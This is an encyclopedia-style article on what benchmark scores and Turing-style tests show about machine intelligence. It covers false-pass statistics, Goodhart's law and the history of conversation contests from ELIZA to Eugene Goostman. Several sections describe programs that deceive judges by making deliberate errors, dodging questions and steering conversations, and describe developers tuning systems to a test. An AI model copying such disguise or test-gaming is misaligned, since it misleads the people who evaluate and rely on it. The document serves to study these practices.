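# Benchmark tests as measures of progress in machine intelligence

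## Two ways to read a test result

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare systems. A milestone test is a single task or contest, and people take success at it to mark a stage in machine intelligence. Examples are beating the world chess champion and passing for human in a typed conversation (the Turing test). When a machine passes either kind of test, it is often unclear what the result shows about the machine beyond the fact that it passed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, observes that among people who believe large language models (the systems behind chatbots) have passed the Turing test, some infer that the models show signs of intelligence and others deny it.

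People commonly read a benchmark result in two ways. In the capability reading, the result is evidence that the system has the ability named in the test, so a program that scores high on a reasoning benchmark can reason. In the distance reading, the result is only a sign of what the system still lacks. If a program passes a reasoning benchmark it used to fail, that shows only that it has closed one gap.

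Both readings appeared on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Astra had scored as high as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out alone. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that this declaration rested on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, published the same score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and called it meaningful progress, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It explained that its tests are designed to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

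Part of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while ARC Prize means the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But the two sides would still differ in logic if they adopted one definition. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. This criterion covers every task anyone might still think of, so a single failure can show that a system does not meet it, but passing any one test cannot show that it does.

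### From a score to a capability

A score records what a system did on one set of items, while a capability is what the system can do across a range of tasks and conditions. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so a benchmark has to serve as a proxy for capability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into categories. Few people needed those exact categories, but researchers cared about ImageNet because they took a good score as a sign that a model could handle images in general.

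*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides that step into three inferences. Generalization is the inference from the scored items to new items of the same sort. Ordinary statistics can justify it if the model is independent of the test data, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Extrapolation is the inference from one benchmark to other benchmarks for the same task. Conceptualization is the inference from benchmarks to the task itself. No sample size is enough to justify it, because it depends on whether the items and the scoring rule capture what the task is.

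On newer sets of images similar to ImageNet's, models keep roughly the same ranking, but their absolute scores drop a long way. The evidence therefore supports "this model classifies images better than that one" much more firmly than "this model classifies images with 4% error". The scoring rule is another problem. A model gets full credit when the official label is among its five guesses, however bad the other four are. A model that labels a miniature schnauzer correctly and adds "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets the point, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier and two objects from the street gets nothing.

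A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the concept it claims to measure. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the problem in 1955 for psychological tests of attributes that have no agreed direct measure, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies their account to AI. A test of "reasoning", for example, needs some argument that its items call for reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three rival views of what that argument should look like. On the first, scores should correlate with other measurements as a theory of the concept predicts. The second examines the evidence and assumptions behind each use of a score, and the third requires that the attribute exist and cause the scores. Many benchmark designers supply no argument at all. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks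 in 2025. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap*, more than half used a contested definition of the concept they tested or gave none, and slightly under half reported no validation.

A larger test does not necessarily show which ability a score reflects. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. That fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the odd hypothesis that they are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Benchmark results have the same problem, with less contrived alternatives. A high score on legal questions fits "general legal reasoning", but it also fits "answering questions about a text supplied with the question" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions may predict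 the same results on every test item but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on finding current authorities. Adding more items of the same kind may not rule out any of them.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in light of evidence, quantifies this worry. The calculation uses the rates of false passes, where a system passes without having the ability in question, and false fails, where a system fails despite having it.

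Suppose that before the test the chance that a system has the ability is 0.2, and that a system with the ability passes with probability 0.9. Picture 1,000 such systems. Two hundred have the ability, and 180 of those pass. If 5% of the other 800 pass by some other route, they add 40 false passes. That makes 220 passes, 180 of them by able systems, so a pass raises the chance of ability from 0.2 to about 0.82. Now suppose that 60% of the systems without the ability pass. There are 480 false passes beside the same 180 true ones, and a pass raises the chance only to about 0.27. As a formula:

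P(ability, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × false-pass rate)

The able systems performed identically in the two cases. Only the incompetent ones changed, and they decided what the pass was worth.

This is clearer in odds. Before the test, the odds of ability are 1 to 4. A pass multiplies these odds by the pass rate of able systems divided by the pass rate of the rest. This multiplier is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, on the strict test and 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, on the lax one. If able systems always passed the strict test, the multiplier would rise to 20 and the chance of ability after a pass would rise from 0.82 to 0.83. Cutting the false-pass rate to 1% instead would raise the multiplier to 90 and the chance to 0.96. If 90% of incompetent systems also passed, the multiplier would be 1 and a pass would be no evidence of ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026)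 applies the same arithmetic to another kind of positive result, a reproduced finding of harmful output, whose weight as evidence it puts at one divided by the procedure's false-positive probability.

The same calculation applies to failures. On the strict test, 760 of the 800 systems without the ability fail. If able systems fail 10% of the time, they account for 20 of the 780 failures, and a failure lowers the chance that a system has the ability from 0.2 to about 0.03. If able systems fail half the time, they account for 100 of 860 failures, and the chance falls only to about 0.12. The distance reading depends on this calculation, because a failure marks a real gap only if false fails are rare. They are not always rare. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that increase for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score also depended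 on the setup, at 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

The conclusion also depends on how likely the reader thought it was, before the test, that the system had the ability. Someone who put that probability at 0.5 would raise it to about 0.95 after a pass on the strict test and to 0.6 after a pass on the lax one. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore agree on the score and both error rates but still disagree about whether the system has the ability.

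The example is simpler than real testing. Abilities come in degrees, so "has the ability" must mean reaching some threshold. The false-pass rate is also harder to find in practice, which is the larger difficulty. Finding it takes either systems known to lack the ability or a further check that can tell good passes from bad ones. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle customers' requests in regulated businesses, has such a check. It records whether the agent reached the right outcome and, separately, whether it followed the required process. In 840 runs by seven models, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of those failed the process check. *CXBench* calls these false passes, in a narrower sense than the one above, because an agent that skipped a required step may have been able to take it. Still, anyone who took a right outcome as proof of compliant work would have been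 wrong about four times out of five.

Different rates are easy to confuse. In the same data, the 466 false passes are 55% of all runs and 80% of the runs with the right outcome. Neither figure corresponds to the 5% or the 60% in the worked example, which are shares of the systems without the ability. On the lax test above, 60% of incompetent systems pass, but 73% of passes are false because incompetent systems outnumbered competent ones.

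### When developers aim at the test

A test's false-pass rate depends on the systems that take it, and those systems change once developers know the test. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. AI is unusually exposed to it because, as Nguyen points out, researchers optimize the same metrics they use to assess progress, in a much tighter loop than anything in medicine or physics.

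Developers can raise the false-pass rate without meaning to. Test answers can get into the training data, and a model can learn to exploit features of the items that give away the answers. Choosing which result to report also raises the rate, even if nobody cheats and no test items leak. If a developer builds 18 variants that all lack the ability, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. If the developer's systems do have the ability, at least one is almost certain to pass. From the same starting probability of 0.2 that the ability is present, an announcement that "our system passed" raises the probability to about 0.29, whereas a pass by a single system picked in advance would have raised it to 0.82.

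Developers can also build their own understanding of a test into the system. ARC Prize argues that when a program has extensive task-specific knowledge that people taking the test lack, its score measures how cleverly the developer encoded that knowledge. It is often hard to tell how much this applies to a given result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the ARC Prize contests that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. For the puzzles, several agents write and test candidate programs separately, and another component inspects and revises their answers. For the games, agents try short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so some part of the system works out new rules as it plays. But Frieder credits the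 ranking to many complementary choices of design, inference and training, not to the underlying language model alone.

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and the damage it predicts does not always appear. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models to ImageNet for years, and Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set from scratch to measure the effect. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. The models' ranking held, however, and the newer, more accurate models dropped less. If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have dropped at least as much as the older ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the images.

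Working to pass a test can also produce the ability it is meant to measure. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and credits a neural network's win on ImageNet in 2012 with starting the deep learning boom. Years of work on a test may raise both the prior chance that a system has the ability and the false-pass rate, and the value of a pass depends on how much each has risen.

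It does seem settled that a test result needs a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. The same passing score may therefore carry quite different weight in a test's first month than it does two years later. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, would go further and look for evidence of intelligence in the mechanisms inside the systems instead of relying on scores. This could expose false passes that behaviour alone doesn't reveal, if researchers can understand the mechanisms well enough.

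People had to guess the false-pass rate in advance for Turing's imitation game, the conversation contests and the chess matches. Research on shortcuts explains how false passes arise, and research on elicitation (the prompts, tools and time that draw out a system's best performance) explains how false fails do. Both error rates also bear on what many scores measure together, whether the gap between two scores shows the size of a difference in ability, what remains unmeasured after a system beats a test, and how well test results predict performance in real work.

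## What Turing's imitation game was meant to show

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known milestone test in 1950, when digital computers were still new. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would have required definitions of "machine" and "think", and Turing thought that definitions based on ordinary usage would reduce the question to an opinion poll. He therefore replaced it with a question about a game.

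### The game and the forecast

In the imitation game, an interrogator sits alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman known only as X and Y, and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. She can add "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but the man can type the same thing. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

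The players communicate by typed messages so that looks and voices don't affect the result, and the questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, sets a simple chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness declines the sonnet, finds the checkmate and, after about 30 seconds, gives the sum as 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he explains later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

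Turing was inconsistent about who plays against the machine. At first the machine replaces the man and competes with a woman, but when he restates the question a few pages later, its opponent is a man. Most readers take the game to be a contest between a machine and a human of either sex, in which the interrogator tries to identify the human. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, call this the species test and think Turing meant the other version, the gender test. The choice affects how hard the game is, because in the gender test the interrogator is looking for differences between men and women and may never consider that one witness is a machine.

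Turing also predicted that in about fifty years programmers could make computers play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

Turing offered the 70% as a prediction about the state of computing around the year 2000, but people often treat it as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its interrogators. His criterion was the comparison with the game between a man and a woman, and he never put a number on that. An interrogator who cannot tell the witnesses apart and guesses will be right 50% of the time. One who is right 70% of the time might be recognizing the machine with certainty in 40% of conversations and guessing in the rest (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). If interrogators correctly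 picked out the woman in 60% of the original games, a machine that they identified 70% of the time would fulfil the prediction but not meet the criterion.

Even specialists have mistaken the prediction for a target. Hayes and Ford describe 70% as a target that Turing set for the machine, and they give the time limit as 10 minutes. The philosopher James Moor, in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001), read the figure as a prediction and judged that a contest in 2000 had disconfirmed it. Turing came closest to stating a pass mark in a 1952 BBC discussion, which Rapaport quotes. He said the machine had to fool "a considerable proportion" of a jury with no expertise in machines.

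### What a pass would prove

Turing defended the game partly by comparing it to an oral examination. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that examiners already play the game, without the second witness, under the name of *viva voce*, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Rote learning is poor preparation for such questioning because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the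 last answer.

Rapaport points out that language models readily give reasons for what they have written, but a reason may be a rationalization that played no part in producing the answer. People rationalize too, and Rapaport mentions split-brain patients who invent explanations for their own odd behaviour. A *viva voce* therefore shows that the witness can give a good reason when asked, but it is weaker evidence about how the witness arrived at the original line.

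There are three main accounts of what success in the game would establish. On one, Turing was defining thinking as the ability to win. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objects that this would make the test infallible by definition, so nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent or whether one that failed had been unlucky. Turing's text gives this account little support, since he refused to define thinking. He also conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking and still lose, because its thinking was so unlike a person's. He accepted this limitation so long as passing was enough to show that a machine could think.

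Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, treated success in the game as inductive evidence of thinking, which later evidence could outweigh. He rejected the claim that the original question was meaningless, arguing that if it were, nobody could judge whether the game was a good replacement for it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, recounts the dispute that followed. A critic named Stalker replied that a machine's success was better explained by its following a computational procedure than by intelligence. Moor answered that intelligence explained the success at least as well. Stalker's explanation competes with Moor's only if following a procedure excludes intelligence, and a conversation will not change the mind of anyone who already believes it does.

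In the third account, the game shows how people come to treat machines as intelligent. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists this as the response-dependence view. Rapaport compares the interrogator to the judge of a cooking contest, whose verdict depends on the judge's tastes as well as on the dish. Neither cooking nor intelligence has an independent gold standard. Rapaport cites Turing's 1948 remark that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. A "credulous" judge who chats with a language model may take it to be intelligent, while an "incredulous" expert who probes it for weaknesses may not. Rapaport thinks that the models may well not be intelligent, but that whether people take them to be matters more. On this account, passing the test gives no reason to trust what a model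 writes.

Only Moor's account fits the capability reading. On his account, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how often machines without intelligence would pass, so an objector has to show that they could pass often. Rapaport may be right about how people behave, but describing their verdicts doesn't show whether those verdicts are correct.

### A machine that looks up its replies

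In 1981, Block tried to show that a machine could have every conversational ability the game demands and no intelligence at all. He imagines a team of programmers with a very large grant who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might write the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the whole list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and continues in the same way.

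This machine would reply sensibly to anything the interrogator could type in the hour. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance, including any clever puns. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so good behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is intelligent.

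Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it as a counterexample to a claim about what intelligence is. He raises the objection himself that nobody could build it. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the machine's list contains 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

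Shieber grants this and then asks how much it costs the test in practice. A conversation that carries *n* bits of information can go in about 2ⁿ ways, and the table needs an entry for each of them. The table's size therefore doubles with every extra bit, and any limit on its size sets a limit on the length of conversation it can cover:

- The smallest region that could hold one bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits in a cubic metre.
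- The part of the universe that could have affected any given place is smaller than a cube 15 billion light years on each side, or about 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
- Multiplying the two gives a capacity of 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber raises this to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.
- The longest conversation that such a table could cover is log₂(10²⁰⁰), or roughly 670 bits.

English text carries about one bit per character, because the preceding letters make most characters easy to predict. So 670 bits is about 670 characters, or 140 words. At 200 words a minute, a lookup table the size of the universe would run out of replies in less than a minute. Even if the estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or four minutes of conversation.

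The calculation applies to a machine that can answer whatever the interrogator might have typed, but a real test samples only a few conversations. Shieber uses statistics to infer from such a sample how the machine would do across all possible conversations. If a machine would respond sensibly in no more than half of them, the probability that it does so in more than 75% of *k* conversations chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

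These odds assume that the conversations are independent random draws from all possible ones. Human interrogators don't choose questions at random; they ask about the weather, childhood and favourite films, which a programmer can prepare for. Shieber points out that a shrewd interrogator can do better than random sampling by following up on weak answers. A friendly interrogator who keeps to topics the machine handles well can do much worse, yet the transcript will look just as impressive to an outsider. This is why Shieber says that a transcript proves little to anyone who did not ask the questions.

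Block also offers a smaller machine as a fallback. People in a long test misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine could match them without the full table's perfect replies. It might combine a modest set of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychotherapist by spotting key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. Shieber's limit does not rule out such a hybrid, because the hybrid doesn't store an answer to everything. Experiments with real judges would have to settle whether one could pass. Shieber's argument rules out pure memorization as a source of false passes, but he says other arguments against the test might still succeed.

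### Human intelligence and intelligence in general

Block's machine would pass the test without being intelligent. The psychologist Robert French was more concerned that intelligent machines would fail it. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agrees that any machine able to pass would be intelligent, but argues that only something that had lived a human life could do so.

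He makes the point with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they devise a Seagull Test. They watch a seagull and a machine on two radar screens, and they certify the machine as able to fly only if they can never tell the two apart. The test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds. Although the philosophers rightly say that failing the test does not prove that something cannot fly, the test detects only the seagull's way of flying.

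French then describes questions that would expose a machine. Before the game, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. The interrogator then asks both witnesses the same questions and compares their ratings with the group's averages. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it brings to mind words such as "ugly", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because "snugly" and "cuddly" outweigh the "ugly" in it. Nobody can look these reactions up, and people acquire them over a lifetime without noticing. The questions can also use ordinary words. Someone who has played in piles of autumn leaves can say how good dry leaves are as a hiding place, though no dictionary mentions it.

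French argues that the interrogator cannot simply agree to avoid such questions, because any question about categories or analogies draws on the same associations. Typed answers can even reveal physical differences. A person with eyes on their knees would have different associations with bicycles, trousers and crowded corridors, and a patient interrogator could detect this. A decade later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) still held that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test.

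In making that prediction, French underestimated how much of human experience people have put into writing. A program can estimate how strongly people associate two ideas from how often the words occur together. One simple program, with no experience of the things it was rating, answered a sample of French's own rating questions by querying a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. Language models also learn from text, in far more elaborate ways. This weakens French's case that a machine without human experience must fail. It also removes one of his reasons for being impressed by a pass, because a machine that can pick up human associations from text could answer his questions without having lived anything like a human life.

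French's main point holds, and Turing had already conceded most of it. An intelligent machine can fail the game, so failure is poor evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. This makes the game a poor measure for the distance reading. A machine that fails because it rates cereal names oddly differs from people in a way that may have little to do with intelligence. French adds that the game gives only a pass or a fail, whereas dogs, monkeys and eight-year-old children plainly differ in intelligence.

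### The game as an experiment

Hayes and Ford object to the design of the game. Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment to detect nothing, yet a machine passes Turing's game when the interrogator fails to find a difference. The interrogator may fail because there is no difference or because they asked the wrong questions. The result depends heavily on the interrogator's skill, and Turing specified only an "average" interrogator. Interrogators also change over time. Hayes and Ford report that judges in the Loebner competition, an annual contest for conversation programs, had learned to recognize anything that resembled ELIZA. Some also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organized paragraphs.

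Statistics can deal with part of this objection. Researchers can report how often interrogators are right, with a margin of error, instead of just saying they found no difference. If interrogators are right in 50 of 100 conversations, their true success rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. If they are right in 5,000 of 10,000, the range narrows to 49% to 51%. Researchers can also include a crude program to check that the interrogators can catch one. A success rate provides the partial credit that Hayes and Ford say the game cannot give, since a machine that interrogators catch 70% of the time has done better than one they catch 95% of the time. But the rate still describes a particular group of interrogators, and more conversations with the same people will not show how well sharper interrogators would have done.

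Hayes and Ford also object that, to win the game, a machine has to hide anything it does better than people. One winner of the Loebner competition sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. They say that a programmer who takes the species test seriously will build "an artificial con artist". Turing's own plan to have the machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic supports their point. Developers who work towards such a test spend effort on disguise, which can raise the false-pass rate without making the machine more capable.

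Hayes and Ford also compare the game with flight, but they use the comparison to question imitation as a goal for research. For centuries inventors tried to copy birds, and around 1900 the United States granted a patent for a feathered flying suit. Copying made sense while nobody understood how birds flew, but progress came when engineers such as the Wright brothers gave up imitation and worked separately on lift, power and control. Aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but they cannot land on a branch, and none would pass a Turing test for flight. By the same reasoning, Hayes and Ford want AI researchers to stop trying to reproduce human conversation and to build machines that extend human thinking. This is a strong argument against the game as a goal but a weaker one against the game as evidence, because if an aircraft did somehow pass for a bird in flight, nobody would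 doubt that it could fly.

### Opinion 75 years later

In October 2025 computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and historians met at the Royal Society in London to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they agreed the test was no longer useful. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled Weizenbaum's shock at how quickly normal people formed delusions about ELIZA, and suggested scientific papers should have a half-life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said language models arguably do pass the test, but called them "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the same weakness in people.

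These speakers were worried about false passes. ELIZA is an awkward example of one because, according to the same report, it failed the Turing test. The people who confided in it were not interrogators trying to expose a machine, so their reactions are better evidence of everyday credulity than of how a determined questioner would do. Sarah Dillon of Cambridge University objected to how people read Turing's paper. She counted seven imitation games in it and said that a pass would prove only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. She also cited Turing's student Robin Gandy, who recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with relish, as propaganda. Goncalves (2020) likewise concludes that Turing must have meant the game as a thought experiment. If so, many complaints about its experimental design apply to how other people have used it rather than to Turing's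 own purpose.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had anticipated the meeting's verdict in an August 2024 *Science* essay, *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*. In its conclusion, reproduced in afairless's *What I Read* (2024), she expected the test to become "yet another casualty" of those shifts and suggested that fluent language may not be conclusive proof of general intelligence. Her wording leaves open whether people learn something about intelligence when a machine passes a test or merely move the standard. Pantsar's *Intelligence is not deception* (2025) observes that reported passes have had relatively little effect, although nearly every AI textbook still covers the test. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a group writing in *Science* in August 2026 argued that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of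 AGI, years after researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark.

The test still has defenders. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* argues that passing is good evidence of intelligence, though failing is poor evidence against it, and that neither result shows whether a system is conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Shieber quotes, wrote in 1985 that Turing's test was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and challenged anyone to improve on it. Rapaport notes that Dennett later distinguished friendly conversation from aggressive probing. Most of the evidence that people are easy to fool comes from friendly conversation. Dennett was defending a test in which the interrogator may ask anything and tries to catch the machine out, so stories about ELIZA's admirers do not show that it is easy to pass.

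## How programs have passed as human in conversation tests

The interrogators in real conversation tests have rarely been as determined as Dennett wanted. Most were members of the public who had a few minutes to ask questions, sometimes under rules that discouraged awkward ones. The programs that did best relied on what such people tend to overlook or forgive.

### ELIZA and PARRY

According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and its fame as a chatbot was an accident.

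ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) looks up the words of the user's sentence in a list of keywords and selects the highest-ranked match. One rule attached to that keyword splits the sentence into parts, and another builds a reply from them. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA finds "you" and "me", discards everything before "you", and inserts the word between them into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat any other word in that position the same way. If it finds no keyword, it makes a generic remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

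Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the part of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies that reason, along with any background knowledge and insight they credit to the therapist.

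The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program PARRY played a paranoid patient. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) recounts a 1972 experiment in which psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid patients often ignore questions or give irrelevant answers, so PARRY's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum responded with a mock proposal for a model of an autistic patient that never replied, which he said would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The psychiatrists were experts, but they had only transcripts and could not follow up on a suspicious answer.

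### The first Loebner contest

On 8 November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first contest for the Loebner Prize, which its organizers billed as the first real Turing test. They knew that no program of the time could pass under open questioning, so they made the test easier. Each program and each human witness talked about a single topic, and the rules told judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organizers also chose judges without special expertise in computing.

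Ten judges questioned six programs and two people. The organizers had planned for four people, but some of the rented computers failed, and the resulting delay cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to seven. Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the humans began. On average they ranked both people above all six programs, but eight of the 60 verdicts on programs were "human". Five of those went to Joseph Weintraub's program, two to Colby's entry, and one to a program that simulated a seven-year-old. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, one of them reasoning that no human would know so much about him.

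The scoring probably added to the errors. The organizers had told judges that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who mistook a person for a machine then had to call a machine human to reach two. Robert Epstein, who organized the contest, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

Weintraub won $1,500 with a program whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber, a referee, points out that this is a style, not a topic. The program used ELIZA's methods. Its nonsense fit the declared topic, and a judge could take an apt reply as a sign of wit. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules prohibited, to see whether the program repeated it later.

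Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win but faulted the contest for rewarding "cheap tricks" such as dodging questions and inserting random typing errors. Restricting the topic had not made the contest manageable for programs, because people can ask almost anything about any topic. One judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". Shieber distinguished a topic, such as banking, from a task that researchers can test a program on, such as withdrawing money from an account. He feared, though, that any test of behaviour simple enough for the programs of 1991 would reward engineering tricks over scientific progress.

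Shieber compared the Loebner Prize to an imaginary contest for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and held every year. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first round. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so the other contestants build bigger springs, and 25 years later the organizers announce that the field has made little progress. Epstein had similarly said that AI had made little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber's comparison counts against treating contest scores as a measure of either a program's capability or the field's distance from success, since the research that eventually produced better conversation did not raise the scores while that research was under way.

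Later contests dropped the restriction on topics, but the programs kept playing characters. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, which had opinions ready on the previous evening's news about President Clinton. The 1998 winner played a teenage castaway using the internet to call for rescue.

### Eugene Goostman

The program Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. In June 2014 it took part in a contest at the Royal Society in London, and the organizers declared it the first machine to pass the Turing test. Warwick and Shah (2015) published the transcripts behind that claim in *Can machines think?*. Thirty judges each questioned Eugene and a hidden human side by side for five minutes, and ten of them (33%) failed to identify Eugene as a machine. Warwick and Shah treated 30% as Turing's pass mark.

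According to the case notes, six judges called Eugene human and four marked it "unsure", which the score sheet allowed. Many reports said that it had convinced all ten. Four of the six also called the real person human, although they knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine. The other two called the person a machine.

The result was also close. If one more judge had identified Eugene as a machine, the figure would have been exactly 30%. With only 30 judges, the margin of error runs from about 19% to 51%. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* reports that the program fooled 25% of judges in 2008 and 29% in 2012. Warwick and Shah saw steady improvement in the best machine's performance, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

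Critics said that Eugene's invented character excused its bad English and ignorance. Communications of the ACM reports that Eugene's developers had put more work into its personality and life history than their rivals had. But the character explains only part of the result, because Eugene seldom revealed it. In the ten conversations that fooled judges, Eugene gave its age only once. One judge took it for an adult native speaker of English, and another for a teenage girl.

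Eugene also uses a simpler tactic in all ten transcripts, asking about the judge's job or home. "And I forgot to ask you where you are from" could follow almost any message, and a judge who answered had less of the five minutes left for questions. Eugene did less well when the judge kept control of the conversation. The human witnesses also helped Eugene. The organizers had asked them just to be themselves and offered no reward for being convincing. Many of their answers were short and dull, and one witness apparently didn't know what the Royal Society was, although the test was taking place in its building.

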